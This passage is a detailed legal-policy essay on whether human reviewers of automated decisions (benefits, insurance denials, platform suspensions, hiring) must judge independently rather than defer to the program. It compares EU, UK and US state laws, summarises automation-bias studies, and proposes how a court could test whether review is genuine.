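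Suppose an employee in Uber's Kraków team clears 40 flagged drivers in a month and is fired for it. Uber could argue that the directive protects only the staff who do the regular evaluation. She could answer that someone who only writes a report every two years has little use for the authority to override individual decisions, so the directive must also protect people like her. Her reading seems better, but no court has had to decide the question.

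The rule that a human must decide covers suspensions as well as permanent deactivations, so it would apply to automated suspensions like those for which the Dutch authority fined Uber. Courts must also be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. The drivers in Amsterdam could have used such an order to learn what Uber's reviewers had done.

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and most missed the deadline. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had acted, and eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to an unofficial count by the campaign group Human Rights Watch in *EU* (2026). A month earlier, The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) reported that no country had fully written it into national law. Spain and Belgium already had laws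 that presume platform workers to be employees, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, but those laws relate to a different part of the directive.

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission was still urging governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The Commission can take late governments to court. Until a government acts, a driver generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, so its protection is of little use yet to a reviewer in Germany.

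### Awareness and separate checks

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. *Article 14* of the Act requires suppliers of these systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and, "in any particular situation", decide to "disregard, override or reverse" that output.

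Article 14 also names automation bias, which is unusual in a law. But it only requires the supplier to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output. An officer can know about automation bias and still uphold every refusal because she has four minutes for each file. A warning on her screen might satisfy the wording of this requirement without changing any of her decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess whether oversight is effective, and lists awareness of automation bias among the things a test would have to cover.

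Article 14 is mainly about the system's design, while Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article covers what the organisation may tell those people to decide.

The strictest part of Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Requiring separate checks addresses one weakness of Uber's two-person rule, that the second employee might just adopt the first one's conclusion. Both people may still study the same misleading photograph, which is the rule's other weakness.

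The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so governments can remove the second check where a false match could do the most harm.

The European Union's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring and face matching, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. If a type of system is already on the market by the relevant date, the rules generally won't cover it until its design changes significantly.

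The postponement did not change the wording of Article 14. But the Commission can now limit the oversight requirements for some product-based systems if other EU law gives equivalent protection.

### Meaningful involvement

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and California's privacy regulations, whether a decision counts as automated depends on the human reviewer. In the UK, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can add detail through regulations.

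The ICO's guidance on AI, issued before the Act, partly fills the gap. The ICO expects reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, to weigh it against all the available data, and not to apply it routinely. The officer in the hardship-payment example would probably fail this standard because she never opened the bank statements. The case would be harder if she had read them and then followed the program because her manager had told her to unless it was clearly wrong.

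The Act also permits most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, including human intervention on request, but keeps tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Companies therefore have less reason to use a token reviewer to avoid admitting that a decision is automated. But the law does not describe the human who must intervene when a person asks for it after the decision.

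California's regulations are more specific. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company's technology falls outside that definition only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision "based on their analysis".

The last phrase can be used against an instruction to defer to the program. Suppose an officer analyses the bank statements and concludes that the man qualifies. If she may change the result only for an obvious error, she lacks authority to act on her analysis. A company that gave such an instruction would have to treat the program as automated decision-making technology. It could still use the program, but would have to notify people and generally let them opt out.

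A company doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human reviewer, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, but the regulations don't expressly ban deference. They also don't cover insurance or public benefits, so neither Cigna's patients nor the man with the funeral money could use them.

### Independent professional judgment

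Arizona and California have gone further for health insurance. Arizona's HB 2175 requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The doctor must exercise "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which can include a nurse or a colleague as well as a program.

If Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, they could hardly have met the duty to review each denial individually. The rule against relying "solely" on a program's recommendation is less demanding. Suppose a doctor reads a patient's file and thinks the patient probably needs another week of care, but refuses it because the program recommends against it. The doctor hasn't relied "solely" on the program, having also read the file, but hasn't exercised independent judgment either. The patient would therefore have a stronger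 argument under the requirement of independence.

Under California's SB 1120, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and it must not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking". Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that care is unnecessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software also may not base its determination solely on data about a group. An insurer that relied only on an estimate like nH Predict's, which is drawn from other patients, would have difficulty complying.

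SB 1120 specifies less than Arizona's law about the professional's state of mind. It requires her to consider the relevant information and forbids software from replacing her, but it does not require her judgment to be independent. An insurer might argue that a doctor who considers everything required and then gives great weight to the program's output has still made the decision. That argument is weaker if the insurer ordered her to give the output that weight, because the insurer's rule would then decide the close cases.

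Many patients can't use either law. Federal law overrides much state law for Medicare Advantage plans, and ERISA generally bars states from applying their insurance laws to employers that pay for health benefits out of their own funds.

### What became of Colorado's right to appeal

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have let people appeal an unfavourable automated decision, with human review if technically feasible. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

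The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers fewer duties but describes the reviewer much better. It gives a person who receives an adverse decision the chance to have "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence available. She must also be able to understand the main factors behind the output and be someone who "does not default to the system output".

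This last requirement concerns deference itself. Suppose a reviewer reads a tenant's rental history, finds the evidence evenly balanced, and lets the program's rejection settle the matter. She might satisfy several of the other laws, because she considered the evidence and didn't rely solely on the program, but she has defaulted to the output in the ordinary sense of "default."

The right has serious limits. A company must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a lender expects to earn $20 on a small loan and a proper review costs $30, it could argue that reviewing refusals isn't commercially reasonable. People who need small loans may be the least able to go elsewhere. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have a right to correct violations.

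The law also excludes technology for preventing fraud and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. The spreadsheet exclusion might cover a tool like Canada's Chinook. The law generally exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026). These organisations usually include health insurers.

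Draft rules that the attorney general published in August 2026 would require more independence. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, they call for "an independent reviewer" who, "whenever feasible", is neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. The federal regulation on benefit claims is similar but has no exception for feasibility.

The draft also barred the reviewer from using automated decision-making technology in the review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. This would prevent a second reviewer from just running the same program again, a possibility the benefit-claims regulation leaves open. MultiState adds that companies would have to presume that review is reasonable when they deny someone a basic human need in a severe and irreversible way.

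A revised draft of the rules, dated 6 October, would also presume that a program materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output about the person and the outcome matched that output. The company could rebut this, for instance by showing that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and "penalizes accuracy".

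The first point is fair, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate program without being influenced by it. But the presumption only means that the law's duties apply, not that her decisions are unlawful, and the company can rebut it with evidence of what she did. The Amsterdam appeal court expected much the same evidence from Uber.

Crenshaw also argued that the draft goes beyond the Act, which he said requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. His description leaves out the Act's provisions on primary evidence and its ban on defaulting to the system's output. Consumer groups including EPIC wanted stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, when the law is due to take effect. In October, a lawsuit by the AI company xAI that could block the law was still pending.

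### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would have replaced the GDPR's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may make them. It would also have allowed a company to treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. These changes would have made automation easier to justify without changing what a human reviewer has to do.

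The proposal has not become law. The omnibus the EU adopted in July 2026 is a separate measure on AI and does not change Article 22.

### An instruction to follow the program

The table compares how the laws would treat reliance on a program's output, which is what the manager's instruction in the hardship-payment example required.

| Law | Key words | Sole reliance or any deference? | Status in early December 2026 |
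|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Authority "including for overriding automated decisions" | Bars account suspensions with no human decision; no express rule on deference | Deadline passed on 2 December; three countries had reportedly acted |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to "disregard, override or reverse the output" | Bars acting on certain biometric matches alone; no express rule on deference | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
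| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | "Meaningful human involvement" | Allows most sole reliance with safeguards; no express rule on deference | In force since February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Authority to change the decision "based on their analysis" | Allows sole reliance with notice and an opt-out or appeal; no express ban on deference | Companies must comply from 1 January 2027 |
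| Arizona HB 2175 | "Independent medical judgment" | Bars sole reliance and probably a duty to defer | In force since July 2026 |
| California SB 1120 | Software must not "supplant" the professional | Bars sole reliance; deference is less clear | In force since January 2025 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | "Does not default to the system output" | Bars sole reliance and probably deference, on review | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
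| GDPR, Article 22 | "Based solely on automated processing" | Restricts sole reliance; no express rule on deference | In force and unchanged |

Colorado's law would most clearly forbid the manager's instruction, because "uphold unless there is an obvious error" makes the output the default. But the ban applies only to a review that someone requests after an adverse decision, so it would not cover the officer's check before the letter went out.

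Arizona's law would probably forbid a similar instruction to an insurer's doctor, even at the first decision, because she can't exercise independent judgment if she must set it aside whenever the program's mistake is debatable. California's SB 1120 would probably forbid it too, but a court would have to find that the instruction let the software supplant the doctor.

The UK Act and California's privacy regulations would not forbid the instruction, but they could treat the resulting decisions as automated, which would give people other rights. Under the AI Act, the man could argue that an officer who may override only obvious errors can't disregard the output "in any particular situation". But Article 14 applies mainly to the supplier, which may have built a working override button. The Platform Work Directive doesn't mention instructions, though it might protect an employee who disobeyed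 one.

A manager who had to withdraw the instruction could try to get the same result by setting a target agreement rate. The Colorado and Arizona laws would give a claimant an argument against the target, but their wording on reviewers doesn't protect a reviewer who misses it. The Platform Work Directive may protect that reviewer but doesn't expressly ban deference. The older American rules on employee benefit claims come closest to doing both, since they forbid deference on appeal and stop many plans from rewarding staff for supporting denials.

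## Whether independent review improves decisions

Arizona's and Colorado's laws assume that people make better decisions when they don't defer to a program. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption and found that some reviewers catch a program's mistakes, while others replace its correct results with wrong ones.

### Three views of the reviewer

The case for requiring independence is that a reviewer who adopts a program's conclusion also adopts its mistakes. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for an unemployment benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes. A program recommends a ruling based on the hearing transcript and documents, and a human referee signs it if she agrees. If she disagrees, she revises the ruling and the agency investigates the discrepancy, so she can avoid an investigation by signing the program's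 version.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) argue in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that people who have seen a machine's answer tend to adjust from it instead of starting with the evidence. They therefore suggest that a person judge the case first, the machine give a second opinion, and a third party settle any disagreement.

Others think it is enough for the reviewer to have authority and to consider the case properly. On this view, a reviewer who ignores an accurate score throws away evidence, like a doctor who refuses to look at a blood test. Many governments have endorsed something similar, and *The right to human decision* (2026) lists Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that support review by people with final decision-making authority. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) argue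 for giving people the autonomy to contradict a program and helping them recognise its mistakes. They also point out that someone can trust a risk score and still depart from it, because risk may not be the only thing that matters.

A third group would rely less on individual reviewers. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies create a "false sense of security" that lets agencies adopt flawed programs and avoid responsibility for the harm. Green prefers institutional oversight, which would require an agency, before adopting a program, to justify using it and show that the proposed human checks work.

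*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) questions whether people should have such a right. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq finds each justification he examines wanting and proposes that people should insist on better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them. Independent review does little for a claimant if the reviewer refuses a valid claim.

### Judging before seeing the answer

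Recent experiments with language models give some support to each view. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model performed well alone. Reviewers who are free to reject a model's advice can therefore still follow it when it is bad, or fail to benefit when it is good.

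An older study of mammograms measured the effect of wrong advice more clearly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The review calls it plausible that the confident prose of language models makes this problem worse, but it found no study that tested this directly.

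Agudo and colleagues tested whether people resist an AI's wrong answer better if they judge the case before seeing it. They gave 150 Spanish adults three criminal cases, each with witness statements and an invented AI's opinion on whether the defendant was guilty. In the last case, the AI contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's opinion, 66.2 percent reached the conclusion that the witness statements supported, compared with 36.8 percent of those who judged it afterwards.

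The advantage disappeared once the first group saw the wrong answer. When asked to confirm or change their first judgment, only 43.2 percent were right, which was not significantly better than the 34.2 percent in the group that had seen the wrong answer from the start. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. A reviewer's first judgment therefore needs protection, because much of the benefit may be lost if she can revise it after seeing the program's answer.

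The first experiment also shows why a low rate of agreement with the AI can mislead. Of the 150 people, 25 accepted the AI's wrong answer, 58 gave the right answer, and 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, between what the witnesses and the AI indicated. A manager looking at the overrides would have thought those 67 were resisting the AI, when it had probably moved many of them halfway toward its answer. A benefits officer must either pay or refuse, so it isn't clear how those 67 people would have decided her cases.

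Experts can also abandon a correct first judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, then received AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the advice and moved their estimate across a 25 percent threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38.

The paper reports automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. That figure understates the danger of wrong advice, because the 560 include cases in which the expert was already wrong or the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. An office that gives its reviewers four minutes per file could therefore see a steady agreement rate while its worst mistakes become more serious.

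Laboratory results may not apply to a particular office. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks that suited their work, while many of the others used online workers with no stake in the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable. This gives some support to the Austrian court's demand for signs of automation bias among the job-seekers' own advisers. But wrong suggestions still misled the radiologists in the mammogram study, who were experts doing a familiar task.

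### Screeners with their own evidence

Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better with wrong risk scores. They decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. From August 2016, a program gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, which created an unplanned experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with those the workers had seen, using 11,802 reports in which the workers had a real choice.

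Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the workers chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of the others. They had noticed something that the displayed score did not reflect. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other cases in that range.

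The workers were less successful when a score was too high. The program marked the cases it scored as riskiest for "mandatory" investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one, but they investigated only 66 percent of the marked cases. The share fell to 57 percent among cases marked by mistake, so the workers recognised some false alarms but investigated most. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a case just below the threshold can still be serious.

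De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could listen to the caller and look up the underlying records. When the program wrongly counted a family's earlier contacts with child welfare as zero, the worker could see the correct history. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. Newer staff who had always worked with a score might be less able to decide without one. The study examined past decisions, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered most.

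This study is the best evidence that authority and real consideration can be enough. The workers used the score. After the program began, they investigated more of the high-risk reports and fewer of the low-risk ones, and the share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18 to 21 percent. But they did not treat the score as final, so their review may also count as independent in the sense used here. The study doesn't support asking reviewers to uphold a score they think is wrong.

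Prison officials in Catalonia disagreed with their program much less often. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials departed from RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, in only 3.2 percent of cases, even though only 18 percent of the prisoners it rated high risk went on to reoffend. The second figure covers only the high-risk group, so it doesn't mean that 82 percent of all ratings were wrong. Still, if officials could recognise the mistakes in that group, they would probably have disagreed more often, unless the group was very small.

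Both systems required another person's approval for some or all departures from the program, so an approval requirement can't by itself explain Catalonia's low rate. The Allegheny workers did not investigate 34 percent of marked cases, but that figure is not directly comparable because it covers only the highest scores. Still, a court that learned of a rate like Catalonia's would have good reason to ask what evidence the officials had and what happened to those who disagreed.

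### When overrides make decisions worse

A reviewer who catches most of a program's mistakes can still make its results less accurate. Suppose a program decides 90 of 100 cases correctly. If a reviewer corrects six of the ten mistakes but also changes nine correct results, 13 cases end up wrong instead of ten. A more accurate program gives her more correct results to change by mistake.

An instruction to defer could then improve accuracy. If her manager told her to override only obvious errors, she might correct three mistakes and overturn one correct result, leaving eight cases wrong. So the claim that a deferential review adds no check is too strong. But under that instruction, the remaining mistakes would fall mostly on people like the man with the funeral money, whose circumstances take some work to discover.

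*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015, revised 2017) found evidence of harmful overrides at 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against the rating. The paper counted an exception when, for example, a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired.

Workers stayed substantially longer at locations that had introduced the hiring test, so it was useful even though managers could overrule it. But among the 445 managers in the study, those who overruled it more often tended to hire people who left sooner. Managers also had interviews and CVs, and if they had used this extra information well, overruling the test more often should have led to better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

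The study compares managers, not individual decisions, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. It also had no record of job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. Workers who stay longer might not be better workers, but figures on output per hour, available for some of the companies, gave no sign that exceptions produced faster workers.

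Overrides can also make results depend on who reviews the file. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). In 2023 they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had completed a task, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well on it.

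About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with AI which model they had and warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed the two models equally often. The warning evidently didn't make them more careful, which is discouraging for the AI Act's approach of making overseers aware of automation bias.

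Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model they showed no gender preference, and with the generic model they favoured men. German professionals tended to prefer German applicants and Italian professionals tended to prefer Italians, and this influenced their choices as much with AI as without it. Human review therefore failed to prevent the generic model's discrimination and added the reviewers' own biases.

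Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either model. If accuracy were the only goal, the company should have told them to follow a model.

Some of the generic model's accuracy probably came from using gender and nationality. In the job scenario, it was 91 percent accurate and the fair model was 85 percent accurate, although the researchers hadn't checked either on a separate set of applicants. A reviewer who refused to discriminate might therefore have looked less accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that it is much harder to tell whether a program has unduly influenced a reviewer when people disagree about the right outcome.

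Agreement with a program can be biased too. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people followed an algorithm more readily when it rated black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that another 2019 study found that judges in Kentucky overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was black. An office that checked only overrides or only agreements would miss some of the bias.

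None of these studies compared reviewers ordered to follow a program with reviewers free to decide, which is the comparison a court would most want. In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, the 13 professionals saw it as their job to represent their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. This suggests that, although they had often ignored the AI, they might have followed it if their employer had told them to.

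### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that its MIDAS system had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that MIDAS had referred to an investigator. These are the agency's final figures, from *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The 93 percent error rate that Crootof and colleagues gave for MIDAS comes from an early review of some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016.

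The program was so inaccurate that almost any check would have helped. If the reversals were right, tossing a coin to decide whether to uphold each of the program's findings would have cut the error rate from 85 percent to about 50 percent. The lower error rate in the investigators' cases is therefore only weak evidence of their skill.

According to an earlier statement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. The two groups may therefore have differed, since people who answered the agency may have had different cases from people it never reached. The final figures also leave out 4,955 cases that people had already settled through appeals.

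By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency explained that in 72 percent of those reversals, it had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, averaging would make it look as if she had earned $500 every week, including the seven when she claimed to be out of work.

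An investigator who averaged the wages herself would have made the same mistake even if she had never seen the program's result. Independence from the program would have helped the woman only if the investigator had also been free to question the agency's method. The US Department of Labor later disallowed that method, which addressed the cause of almost 5,000 of the reversals. This strongly supports Green's view that institutions should fix a bad system instead of hoping that individual reviewers will catch its errors one at a time.

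Some reversals don't prove that the person was innocent. The agency reversed these wage cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often didn't do. But another 15 percent of the reversals followed new information from the claimant, and 7.5 percent involved information that arrived after the original decision. The agency also said that most reversals across the whole review involved people who had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Intent is hard for a program to detect by comparing wage records, but an investigator can at least ask why someone filled in a form incorrectly.

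### Facts, forecasts and hearings

The value of independent review depends partly on whether the reviewer has information that the program lacks. The Allegheny workers could check the correct records, and they caught many wrong scores. The radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly assessed, and wrong suggestions misled them. But extra information is not enough, since the hiring managers had information from interviews and still made worse choices when they overruled the test more often.

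The case for an independent reviewer is stronger when the evidence can establish a fact, as in a dispute over savings, than when it supports a forecast, as in most hiring decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish questions whose answers people could in principle discover from predictions about what someone will do. A bank transfer can prove that €2,000 of a man's savings belongs to his sister, and an officer who reads it has little room for bias. An interviewer's impression that someone will stay in a job is much weaker evidence, and a tested program may well predict better. When a reviewer would make a forecast from the same data the program used, an organisation would often do better to test and improve the program than to add a reviewer.

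The value of independent review also depends on its purpose. *Better Together* (2025) argues that human oversight serves accountability and empathy as well as protection against discrimination. If review exists only to reduce errors, an office should tell reviewers to defer if that leaves eight cases wrong instead of 13. But if review also gives people a hearing, the man with the funeral money can object to that instruction even if it works well for others.

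Huq would reply that a human decision has no special value if a machine could make a better one. That is a persuasive argument against a right to have a person sign the letter, but it is less persuasive when the claimant has evidence that the program cannot take into account, because the better decision then depends on someone being willing to consider that evidence.

Giving people a hearing conflicts less with accuracy on appeal, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A reviewer who is free to overturn decisions therefore has more errors to correct and fewer correct decisions to overturn by mistake. The insurers that reversed 95 percent of appealed nursing-facility denials would probably have made many more mistakes if their reviewers had presumed the denials were right. An office with a well-tested program could reasonably limit overrides at the first check, provided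 people could easily reach an independent reviewer afterwards and kept their income while they waited.

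## How a court could test independence

Courts have asked different questions about human review, partly because the duty to provide it came from different sources. In the table, a "final" ruling decided the claim itself, even if a higher court could still have reviewed it. A "preliminary" ruling ordered something before trial, and a "procedural" ruling settled only whether the claim could go ahead.

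| Case | Source of the duty | Who had to show what | Decisive evidence | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accardi (1954) | Immigration regulations | Accardi had only to allege that the Attorney General had made his wishes known | None yet | Accardi won a hearing | Procedural |
| Accardi (1955) | The same regulations | Accardi had to prove dictation | Board members' denials | Accardi lost | Final |
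| Nash v. Bowen (1989) | Federal law on administrative law judges | Nash had to prove coercion to reverse fewer refusals | Trial judge's finding of no direct pressure | Nash lost | Final |
| Velesaca v. Wolf (2020) | Immigration law and regulations | Detainees had to show they would probably win | Release rates before and after June 2017 | Order against the no-release policy | Preliminary, later settled |
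| Kisting-Leung v. Cigna (2025) | Insurance plan and California law | Patients mainly had to allege a breach | Alleged 1.2 seconds per claim | Some claims continue | Procedural |
| Lokken v. UnitedHealth (2025) | Insurance contract | Patients had to allege a broken promise about who decides | Wording of the plan document | Contract claims continue | Procedural |
| Uber drivers (2023) | GDPR | Uber had to support its account of the review | Lack of detail about what staff did | Uber had to explain its decisions to most drivers | Final |
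| SCHUFA (2023) | GDPR | An applicant must show that lenders draw strongly on the score | Finding that banks nearly always refuse low scorers | A score can be an automated decision | Final on the law, facts sent back |
| Austrian job-seeker score (2025) | GDPR | The court asked whether the score would be decisive | Guidelines, training and planned controls | Employment service won | Final, barring an extraordinary appeal |
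| Loomis (2016) | Right to a fair sentencing process | Loomis had to prove reliance on an improper factor | Judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same | Loomis lost | Final |
| Haghshenas (2023) | Duty to decide reasonably | Applicant had to show that the refusal was unreasonable or unfair | Officer's notes on the business plan | Applicant lost | Final |
| Mehrara (2024) | Duty to decide reasonably | Applicant had to show that the reasons were inadequate | Study plan the officer had not answered | Refusal set aside, complaint about software failed | Final |

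Accardi and Loomis lost largely because courts accepted officials' accounts of their own decisions. The New York detainees and the Uber drivers did better because their courts looked for evidence of what staff had done. But nobody in these cases checked whether a reviewer would notice a wrong output, which is the most direct way to find out whether a review works.

A court could combine the most useful questions from these cases with proposals from scholars. No court has adopted the resulting test as a whole:

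1. Find out what the law, contract or policy promises.
2. Obtain the reviewers' instructions, targets and penalties.
3. Check whether reviewers had the time, information and authority to disagree.
4. Compare their overrides with the program's known errors.
5. If doubt remains, test how they behave.
6. Choose a remedy that fits the defect.

The court can often stop before the last step. For example, if the law forbids deference and the manager in the hardship-payment example put his instruction in writing, the claimant has proved the case by the second step.

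### What the organisation promised

Telling reviewers to defer to the program would plainly break the American rule on employee benefit appeals, but it might not break a contract that promises only that clinical staff will decide. If the wording is vague, a court can ask what the reviewer is meant to do. Crootof and colleagues say a reviewer meant to correct errors must be able to change the result, while one meant to justify the result needs to understand the program but doesn't need that power. They suggest that regulators require organisations to state the reviewer's role, and that any that refuse could face fines or a presumption of bad faith in litigation.

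If no rule required an organisation to state what its reviewers do, a judge probably can't presume bad faith from its failure to do so. But she can ask the organisation what they do and hold it to its answer. An insurer that tells customers its doctors catch mistakes shouldn't be able to argue in court that those doctors only explain denials.

The court also has to find the stage that decided the claimant's outcome. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, warn that an early automated step can rule out an outcome even if a human takes part later. Suppose a landlord's program discards 800 of 1,000 applications and an employee independently judges the other 200. A court that tested only her work would find nothing wrong, although nobody considered the 800. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can interpret Article 22 clearly and consistently for many multi-stage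 processes. Even if they are right, a court can still establish which stage decided a particular claimant's outcome.

### Instructions, targets and penalties

Documents are a better starting point than interviews, as the Accardi litigation showed. The order for UnitedHealth's records on training, pay and discipline is a good model. A court should also ask for messages about particular overrides and for details of any software that scores the reviewers.

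*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) describes social media moderators who have seconds to judge each post an algorithm has flagged. Another algorithm then checks their decisions for consistency. A moderator could learn from those checks to agree with the first algorithm, even if no manager told her to.

Pressure can also come from outside the organisation. Many US states require doctors to consult a scoring program before they prescribe certain drugs. Its maker says the score does not replace a diagnosis, but according to Crootof and colleagues, a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. A hospital's staff manual would not show that penalty. The court should therefore ask what happens to a reviewer who wrongly overrides the system and to one who wrongly agrees with it. If only the first is penalised, reviewers have a reason to agree whenever they are unsure.

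### Time, information and authority

Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system in which people rubber-stamp automated decisions. His seven criteria for spotting it include the reviewer's time, qualifications, information, authority and support. He also treats heavy legal liability as a warning sign that the reviewer is there as a "liability sponge".

To judge whether reviewers had enough time, a court needs to know how long a proper review takes. It could time three experienced officers as they carefully review 20 files. If they needed 12 minutes per file and the office allowed four, the office would have to explain which parts of the review its staff were leaving out.

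A reviewer's average time per case can seem adequate even when some people received no real review. The ICO describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up a successful candidate's application but rejects another with a click because of a low score. If she spent 30 minutes on each of ten candidates and five seconds on each of the other 90, her average would be just over three minutes. The court should look separately at people who, like the claimant, received an unfavourable output.

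### What an agreement rate can show

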